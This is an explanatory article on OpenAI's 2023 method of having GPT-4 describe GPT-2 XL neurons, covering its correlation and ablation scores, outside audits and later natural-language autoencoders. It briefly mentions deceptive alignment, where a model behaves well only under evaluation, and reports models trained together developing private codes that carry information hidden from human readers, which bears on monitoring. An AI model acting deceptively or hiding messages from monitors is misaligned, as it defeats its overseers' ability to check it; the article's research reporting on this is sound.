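# The limits of explaining neurons with language models, as Steven Bills and his co-authors stated them

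## What did Bills and his colleagues do, and how well did it work by their own measure?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward part, or MLP, made up of simple units called neurons. At every token, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. A large activation means that the neuron responds strongly at that token. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses what each neuron will respond to, so people have to find out afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which its activation is highest.

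That work is slow and does not scale to networks with billions of parameters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and eight colleagues at OpenAI tried to have a language model do it instead. They used GPT-4, the company's newest model at the time, to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. They then used GPT-4 to grade the descriptions, and most got low grades.

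### The three steps

The method tries to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 is both the explainer, which writes the descriptions, and the simulator, which tests them.

The first step was to have GPT-4 write a description of each neuron. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they put the excerpts with the highest activations into a prompt for GPT-4, after a few worked examples of the task. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reproduce the format in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. It is a long list with one token per line and the activation beside it. Before listing the activations, the researchers set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, as Zhang and Wang (2026) explain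 in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. For a neuron active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, a modified prompt listed only the tokens with nonzero values, so that GPT-4 did not have to look for a pattern among long runs of zeros. GPT-4 replied with a phrase, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*.

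In the second step, the simulator receives only the description and a text, not the neuron's activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the description is vague or wrong, the predictions should be inaccurate.

The third step compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 described the 131st neuron in layer 5 as responding to citations, and the real activations on a passage citing the Testament of Moses fitted that description. A single passage proves little, and the researchers needed a number they could compute for all 307,200 neurons.

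### The explanation score

That number, the explanation score, is the correlation coefficient between the actual and the simulated activations across all the tokens of the scoring texts. Write aᵢ for the actual activation at token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

For example, suppose the actual activations on a five-token text are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0, 2. The averages are 2.8 and 2.4. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 58.4. The squared deviations add up to 60.8 for the actual values and 75.2 for the simulated ones, so the score is 58.4 divided by the square root of 60.8 × 75.2, or about 0.86. The simulator identified both tokens that activate the neuron but predicted far too low an activation for the second.

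Correlation ignores overall scale. Simulated values of 0, 0, 4, 0, 3 would score a perfect 1 here, although every nonzero prediction is half the true value. A score of 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship with the true values.

Scores between these extremes are easier to interpret when squared. Because the score is a correlation, its square is the share of the variance in the actual activations that the simulated ones account for, once they are scaled and shifted to fit as closely as possible. A score of 0.7 squares to 0.49, so the simulation accounts for about half of the variance. The 0.86 in the example above corresponds to about three quarters, and 0.15 to about 2 percent.

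The measure can also give a high score to an incomplete description. Suppose the neuron in the example responds to two unrelated things, one at the third token and the other at the fifth, and the description mentions only the first. The simulator might then predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The score would still be about 0.75, so the description would be credited with accounting for more than half the variance despite omitting one of the neuron's two triggers.

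Researchers still use the simulation score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calculates it with the same correlation and the same scale from 0 to 10, using Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

### Which texts went in

Published accounts of the method disagree about the number of excerpts. Lee and colleagues report that 60,000 excerpts were run through GPT-2 XL and five were shown to GPT-4 for each neuron. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 and twenty. The difference between 50,000 and 60,000 matters little. Zhang and Wang also give five, as do Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, who reused the released activation data. Five is better supported than twenty, particularly since Lee and colleagues worked with OpenAI's own code. The five may have been drawn from a pool of twenty,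 though neither account describes this.

The choice of top-activating excerpts matters more, because it gives GPT-4 almost no information about a neuron's moderate activations. According to Pichat and colleagues, the OpenAI team found that showing GPT-4 more excerpts hardly improved the scores and that including weaker activations lowered them.

The team could score an explanation on five random excerpts alone, or on five random and five top-activating excerpts together, which is called "top-and-random" scoring. Random excerpts alone represent ordinary text more faithfully, but five of them contain only 320 tokens, and many neurons are active very rarely. A neuron that responds to one token in 10,000 has about a 3 percent chance of responding anywhere in such a sample. If it does not respond, the actual activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. *Rigorously Assessing Natural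 Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the released scores as top-and-random correlations over ten excerpts.

Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixed sample. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things, and there may be no short description that fits everything such a neuron does. The team wanted to know whether the method would work if someone solved that problem. The drawback, as Zhang and Wang note, is that the mixed sample gives extra weight to the neuron's strongest responses. A high top-and-random score mostly shows that the description can distinguish text that strongly activates the neuron from ordinary text.

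Researchers also disagree about the scoring texts. Pichat and colleagues write that the simulator predicted activations on the same sequences the explainer had used, while Lee and colleagues and Zhang and Wang describe the scoring texts as new. New texts seem more likely, and they make for a fairer test.

### How the descriptions scored

In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. Later writers have often given the count as 1,000, but that figure was a minimum. Huang and colleagues found about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, or 0.6 percent of the total. At a lower threshold of more than half the variance explained, the count is 5,203, or 1.7 percent. Pichat and colleagues give an average score of about 0.15 but do not say which of the two kinds of scoring texts it refers to.

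Lee and colleagues partly reran the work and got still lower scores. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, had GPT-4 describe them using OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average of 0.12. They also sampled neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release, and these averaged only 0.23. Their simulator was a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which probably explains some of the drop. Neurons picked for their high scores would also be expected to score lower on a rerun, since a few of the original scores will have been high by chance.

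In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, co-author Jeff Wu offered two explanations for the poor results. Some neurons respond to five or six different things with no discernible pattern, while others have a pattern that GPT-4 misses. A low score isn't enough to determine which explanation applies, but comparing GPT-4 with people helps a little. Bills also paid contractors to write descriptions of neurons, and theirs were better than GPT-4's, so part of the failure is due to GPT-4. But the human descriptions also scored low, as Pichat and colleagues report, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty is in the neurons themselves.

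OpenAI called most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations "not very interesting" and said that GPT-4 had not explained many of the interesting ones well. The researchers also found some curious cases. Pichat and colleagues list a neuron that responds to "had" only when the sentence is about how things might have gone differently, one that responds to "together" when it follows "get", and one that responds to a break in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

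Two trends in the results make the method less promising for modern systems. Scores fall from the early layers to the late ones, and Lee and colleagues found most of the thousand best-explained neurons in the early layers. Scores also fall steeply as the subject model grows; Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet". OpenAI suggested that larger models may do worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

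The average score rose, however, as the team used more capable models to write the descriptions. OpenAI found this encouraging because it meant the method should improve as AI does. That was a hopeful reading of the 2023 evidence. Atkinson and Feucht describe the gains from a better explainer as slow, and the models most in need of inspection are far larger than GPT-2 XL.

The team found other ways to raise scores. They asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own description, then revise it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They trained models with different activation functions (the fixed curve inside each neuron), which made the neurons easier to describe. They also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single ones. To check whether their correlation score measured anything real, they compared it with ablation scoring, which needs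 more computation and measures how putting the simulated activations into the model affects its output. They judged correlation a reasonable substitute.

### Who did the work, and what it was for

Nick Cammarata had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring. Bills, the first author, did much of the work of extending the method to a whole model. According to the contributions statement, he wrote the pipeline that collects top-activating texts and, with Saunders, the one that produces and scores the descriptions. He also ran the experiments with human contractors and those that varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model, so the comparison with people and the finding that scores drop in larger models are largely his. He prepared the open-source release and found the neuron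 that responds to broken sequences. Wu and Saunders led the project, and Wu and Jan Leike managed the people on it.

OpenAI presented the work as part of its plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A main part of that plan was to automate alignment research. Two months later, in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described breaking the research into small, well-defined tasks and passing more and more of them to AI systems, with the goal of automating 99 percent or more of the work. Describing a neuron is an especially small and well-defined task of this kind.

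In the longer term, the researchers hoped to inspect OpenAI's largest models for problems that the models' answers might not reveal. The Decoder mentions two in its account of the paper. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well under evaluation but would pursue other goals once in use. The researchers recognised that an audit by a powerful model is worth little if nobody knows whether to trust that model. They hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could do the job, or that the attempt would teach them enough to build more robust audits. OpenAI said there was "still a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

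OpenAI listed four limits alongside the results. A short description may not fit a neuron with complex or unfamiliar behaviour. The method describes what a neuron responds to, but not how it affects the rest of the model. It also leaves out the mechanism behind the response, so it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Finally, it takes a lot of computing.

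## Why does predicting a neuron not show what it causes?

GPT-4's explanations describe which text activates a neuron, but not how the activation affects what the model does afterwards. Suppose, as in a similar example OpenAI used to illustrate this limit, that a neuron in GPT-2 XL activates on every period and on nothing else. If GPT-4 describes it as responding to periods and the simulator predicts its activations exactly, the explanation gets a perfect score of 1. The activation might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation fits both cases equally well, so it does not show how switching the neuron off would change the model's behaviour.

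### Mechanism, effects and unfamiliar text

The period example concerns what later layers do with the neuron's activation. The method also does not explain how inputs and earlier components produce that activation. The neuron might activate because earlier layers pass on the token's identity, or because they detect the end of a sentence, which in edited prose nearly always comes with a period.

These two mechanisms are almost impossible to tell apart on ordinary text, but unusual text can reveal the difference. A neuron that detects the ends of sentences would activate where there are no periods in an unpunctuated chat log, and would stay inactive on most of the periods in a list of web addresses. This is why OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they are "simply describing a correlation".

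The choice of familiar text also matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Wu and Saunders helped write, describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model. People looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction (a weighted combination of neurons treated as one unit) and wrote down what it seemed to represent. Their answers differed dramatically depending on the dataset the texts came from.

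Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers whether two things vary together, the middle one whether changing one changes the other, and the top one whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. A description that predicts activations on new text is evidence only on the lowest rung. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list the paper by Bills and colleagues among works that report such evidence in causal language. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI stated the caveat plainly and the team ran one experiment on the middle rung.

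### Ablation scoring

That experiment, ablation scoring, compares GPT-2 XL's output across three runs on the same text. The first leaves the model alone. In another, the simulator's predictions take the place of the neuron's true activations. In the last, the neuron has its mean activation at every token, so it carries no information about the text. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

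Here m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities on text x, n is the neuron, s(x) is its simulated activations and μ is its mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. "Avg" is an average over the tokens in a text, and E is an average over texts.

Suppose fixing the neuron at its mean shifts the output by 0.010 on this measure, while replacing its activations with the simulated ones shifts it by 0.004. The score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, a score of 0 means they do no better than the mean, and a negative score means they do worse.

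Ablation scoring improves on correlation because it weights mistakes by their consequences. A bad prediction lowers the score only slightly at a token where the neuron hardly affects the output. But the score doesn't show what the effect is. If the simulator predicts the period neuron perfectly, the neuron's ablation score is 1 whether it promotes capital letters or counts sentences. A high score can show that a description is accurate enough to stand in for the neuron, but finding out what the neuron does takes further work.

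The team relied mostly on correlation because it takes much less compute. One ordinary run of GPT-2 XL gives the activations of all its neurons, whereas ablation scoring needs separate altered runs for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht later mistakenly describe ablation scoring as "proposed but not used". The contributions statement credits Wu with the initial ablation scoring experiments and Dan Mossing with the final ones. Leo Gao also studied how to predict the effects of ablation, and Saunders and Wu investigated ablations of specific neurons.

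### The first outside test

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked a sample of 300 of the best released descriptions, those with scores of at least 0.8. They read each one as a strict claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote sentences containing them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

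On average, the neurons activated on 64 percent of the examples that fit their descriptions, a precision of 0.64. Only half of the text that activated them fit the descriptions, a recall of 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. Among these neurons, though, descriptions with higher explanation scores were not more accurate. The correlation was −0.1, although all the explanation scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.

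Huang and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to explain how a poor description can score so well. The neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.50, because the neuron never activates on half of what it covers. The score is based on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", and the simulator gets those right, so the error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If 1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. The other 95 percent of the time, the faulty description gets a perfect score. Catching the error half the time would take 69 random excerpts.

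Some of the actual errors seem to come from descriptions that identify the wrong mechanism. One neuron had the description "days of the week", but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended to miss days of the week that did not follow "on". The word "on" was evidently part of what activated it, but the description would look fine in ordinary text, where days of the week often follow "on". Another neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it activated about as strongly when the researchers replaced "negligible" with "drastic" and "minor" with "major".

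The standard was demanding because any activation above zero counted, so a faint response to an unrelated word hurt the description as much as a strong one. OpenAI had claimed only that descriptions scoring 0.8 or more account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The audit doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that the descriptions are a poor guide to everything else the neuron responds to.

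### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues then tested for causal effects. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into the run on 2023 should change the answer to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, those neurons do not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

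The researchers wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and recalling a country's capital, and GPT-2 XL could do all of them. For each task, the researchers chose neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions tied them to the concept, or by how selectively the neurons activated on tokens for that concept. They then swapped increasing shares of the neurons, from 1 percent up to all of them.

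GPT-4's choices of neurons changed the answer about as often as random choices did, except for numbers. Even there, GPT-4 did far worse than choosing neurons by token correlation, which worked best throughout. Because the best method also relied on correlation, this result is a problem for GPT-4's descriptions in particular. But that method had an advantage, because the researchers measured its correlations on the test inputs, while GPT-4 had seen only excerpts of general text. It was also far from isolating single neurons. In the first layer, 80 percent of the effect came from the best-correlated 20 percent of neurons, which is 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

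Twelve tasks are not many, and a failed task is weaker evidence than a successful one. A success shows that the neurons carry the concept and that the model uses it, but after a failure they might still carry it for a purpose nobody tested. For example, a period neuron that the model uses to count sentences would fail a test of capital letters. Huang and colleagues accept this, but argue that every failure should lower confidence in the description. That seems right, though with only two tasks per concept, a failure shouldn't lower it by much.

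Failures can also come from redundancy, when other units make up for the one that a researcher alters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a clear case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese language model. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Suppressing any one of three features left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three together filled the answers with placeholder text, which tests of one feature at a time would have missed. The damage appeared in 7 of 72 completions, against 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the model equally in random directions, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the damage by itself.

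Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, but such neurons do exist, at least in newer models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that activates on "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of the cases tested, turning its activation up or down could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The researchers found the neuron by tracing which neurons contributed to the answer. A reader would not expect this effect from the neuron's description, which mentions the word "is".

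### Adding causes and effects to the descriptions

In 2024 OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for investigating, for example, why a small language model outputs one token instead of another. Eight of the 2023 paper's ten authors contributed to it, including Bills. It identifies the components that contribute to an output, traces connections between them, and lets the user change their activations and see what happens. This partly supplies both missing pieces, but the tool's automatic descriptions still cover only what activates each component, so the user has to work out the rest. Leike called it a way to "discover circuits manually", as InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* reports. A circuit is a set of connected units that produce a behaviour together.

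*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its descriptions on the tokens that units promote. One method, VocabProj, multiplies a unit's output direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final internal state into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. Another, TokenChange, holds the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from these lists.

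To test the descriptions, the researchers generated text while amplifying the described unit, and more text while amplifying two other units. A language model then had to pick the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Descriptions based on outputs generally did better on this test, while descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting activations. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests, but for units in MLP layers, where Bills and colleagues' neurons are, the model picked the right text only 45 to 50 percent of the time at best.

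In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the period neuron, a feature activates on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output description either added a different aspect or was more general.

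Descriptions that score well on predicting a feature's activations may score worse on describing its effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a score for descriptions of what happens when researchers add to a feature's activation or set it to zero. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, that paper found a negative correlation between this score and several scores based on text that activates the feature.

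Output-based descriptions also have limits. VocabProj captures only a unit's direct effect on the output, not effects that pass through later layers. Both output-based methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as position in a text or a count of sentences.

Steering, or changing a unit's activation to alter the output, can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering it upwards at a moderate strength replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. Steering a comparable feature in Google's Gemma 2 replaced the disclaimer more cleanly, with a collective "we". A researcher who tried only one strength could easily have chosen the wrong label. *Sparse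 Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and are sometimes the opposite of what the researcher intended.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2023 method. It keeps the explainer and the simulator but writes two descriptions for each group of neurons, one of the input tokens that drive the group's activation and one of the output tokens the group makes more or less likely. Both are based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one quantity would change another. The simulator predicts these estimated effects from the descriptions, and the score is again a correlation. On eight groups of neurons that researchers had already studied by hand, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on inputs (0.77 against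 0.78) and higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the automatic descriptions because the system kept the best of 20 attempts.

Arora and colleagues also checked their descriptions by ablation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they switched off the group of neurons labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 percent. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut Austin to 52.7 percent and raised Oklahoma to 22.1 percent. Both results fit the labels. But the system derives its descriptions from a chosen set of prompts, so they may not describe what the same neurons do on other prompts.

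In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained explainers to predict the results of causal experiments. They ran a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced its internal activations at one token with activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it got both right.

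| Explainer | Predicting Qwen3-8B | Predicting Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, trained | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The same model, trained without seeing the new activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, trained | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The same model, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Training helped greatly, and each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. But each experiment replaced activations across a whole block of layers, a far larger unit than a neuron, and the study's descriptions of individual features covered only what activates them. Hiding the new activation from the explainer lowered its score by only three or four points, so most of its success came from the sentence and the location of the change, and little from the internal state it was supposed to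 explain.

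## What do short descriptions, the simulator and the computing bill leave out?

OpenAI wrote that a neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for a short phrase to describe, as with polysemantic neurons. A short phrase may also fail because the neuron responds to a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

A longer description would help with a complicated neuron, but not with one that represents a concept nobody can name. A unit that looks indescribable may only need a different kind of description. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI examined a feature of Pythia, a small language model, that activated on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The feature promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". "Promotes female pronouns" describes it briefly and clearly, but would be very hard to guess from the texts that activate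 it.

### Vague English

Many of the phrases are also vague. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30 percent of the released descriptions. One description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover pizza ingredients, Italian food in general, or both. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. In conversation, people can ask what a vague phrase means, but the 2023 method gives the reader only the phrase.

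Huang and colleagues suggest having the explainer write in a restricted form of English with fixed meanings or, better, in an existing formal language such as a programming language. People would then need training to read the descriptions, which would remove the main attraction of using English.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried something close to this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Six of the nine authors had worked on the 2023 paper. The 2024 paper used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which describes a unit as a collection of token patterns. The method takes a text that activates the unit and cuts words from the front until it finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank, and any position where the unit still activates becomes a wildcard.

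A token pattern either matches a text or doesn't, so a computer can check it against a lot of text with little computation. But token patterns can express very little. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56; for another, they had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. They would probably fail for the GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to "had" only in sentences about how things might have gone differently, because no short list of token patterns picks out those sentences.

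### Strong and weak activations

GPT-4 may omit an important detail from its description if every top-activating excerpt it was given contains that detail, because it has no excerpts without it. Gao and colleagues give an example from the 2023 work, a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score, because random excerpts rarely expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as researchers find rarer and more specific features.

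Descriptions can also be too narrow. EleutherAI uses a similar example, a feature that activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "don't" would never wrongly predict an activation, but it would miss the cases with "won't". In EleutherAI's experiments, descriptions written from the examples that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but did worse on texts that activated it weakly. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations gave better scores overall, though some of the descriptions were too broad to mean much.

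OpenAI's team had found the reverse, that weaker examples lowered the scores. The most likely reason is that the two groups tested their descriptions differently. EleutherAI used texts from every tenth of the activation range, whereas half of the excerpts in OpenAI's top-and-random score were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. A description written from strong examples will look better when it is tested on strong examples. EleutherAI also studied sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, so the tests may not fully explain the difference.

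How much the weaker activations matter depends on what they do to the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each image, which they combined into an impact I. They then calculated what share of a unit's total impact came from the images that activated it most:

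top impact = Σ|I| over the most activating images / Σ|I| over all images

On average, the top 0.2 percent of images accounted for only 1.5 percent of the impact, the top tenth for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent. Strongly activating images had a disproportionate impact, but a description that fits only the top 0.2 percent leaves out nearly all of the unit's impact. The figures may be less extreme in a language model, where many neurons' activations are close to zero on most tokens, so setting them to zero there would change little.

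Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight times "dog" plus another times "pet". A program fits the weights using the whole range of activations. When Oikarinen and Weng put the simulated activations back into the network, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. Like token patterns, these sums are more exact than a phrase but less pleasant to read.

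### The simulator as a reader

An explanation score depends on the simulator as well as the description. If GPT-4 misreads a good description, that description gets a low score. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models were better simulators in the 2023 experiments but still had not reached human performance, so some descriptions probably deserved higher scores than they got. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the same descriptions scored higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with Llama 3.1 70B. Scores from studies with different simulators are therefore hard to compare.

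A high score can mislead too. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Suppose GPT-4 tends to write "formal language" for a neuron that responds to legal contracts, and tends to predict activity on contracts when given that description. The simulator would predict the activations well, but a human reader would expect the neuron to respond to academic papers and wedding invitations. In the extreme case, the description could be a code that means nothing to people.

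Bills and his colleagues checked for this danger by testing whether people preferred the descriptions that scored higher. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people did. This makes it unlikely that the scores mostly reflected a hidden code. It is weaker evidence about any single description, because a person can prefer the better of two descriptions and still predict the wrong activations from it.

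### Natural-language autoencoders

Newer work allows much longer explanations and trains the model that writes them together with the model that reads them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built a system from two language models. The team included Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, who had worked on the 2023 paper. One model, the verbalizer, receives the subject model's whole internal state at one token, a list of thousands of numbers, and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both models for making the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original.

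The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average state. They first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts. This gave a value of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Unlike GPT-4's phrases, each description is about one moment in one text, so it does not explain what any particular neuron does in general.

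Descriptions of a model's internal states can contain useful information. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to find faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own internal states than from the text.

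The descriptions contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 24 percent of claims about details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75 percent of the claims. A model that read only the descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Some unsupported claims may also describe what the subject model expected to come next, and these could be true of its internal state.

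*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that reconstruction can be good even when nearly all the claims in the descriptions are implausible. The researchers started one system from ordinary summaries by Claude and another from deliberately false ones, also by Claude. After training on Qwen2.5-7B, the fraction of variance explained was 0.70 for the ordinary system and 0.68 for the other, although 99.3 percent of the second system's claims were implausible. Even in the ordinary system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during training. Much of the useful information seems to be in the last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the final word correctly. A system trained on that paragraph alone reached 0.67.

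Lek and colleagues also found that false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its own models. The difference might be due to the models or to how the judges counted false claims. Neither result suggests that more training will make the descriptions true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims by changing one at a time and running the reconstructor again. Changing a claim made a measurable difference for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, since the test missed most cases of a topic known to be present. The reconstructions still worked after paraphrasing but failed badly when Dingeto masked the content words, so they appear to depend on the gist of the text and very little on its particulars.

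Dingeto also found the private codes that people had worried about in 2023, though only in small models trained on artificial stories and market listings. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording that carried information only between the two of them. One pair used a detail from a part of the text that the subject model had not yet processed. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the wording affected the reconstruction in 53 to 89 percent of cases. With a reconstructor that had not been trained on the pair's descriptions, this fell to between 8 and 23 percent.

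Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes in spelling or word order. It is weaker evidence against codes made of false statements, because a faithful translation preserves those statements.

Someone using these descriptions to monitor a model needs to be able to tell a true account from a false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions from 40 conversations matched their own internal states perfectly when compared with descriptions of other states. The researchers label their main result "identification without discrimination", and they predicted that a monitor would do no better than chance against a fluent account with one false claim.

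Bazzani and Mossing had some success in reducing the false claims by adding a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Applying it only in a short final phase made the claims much more accurate and did little harm to other results, except for the detection of concepts that the researchers had inserted into the model.

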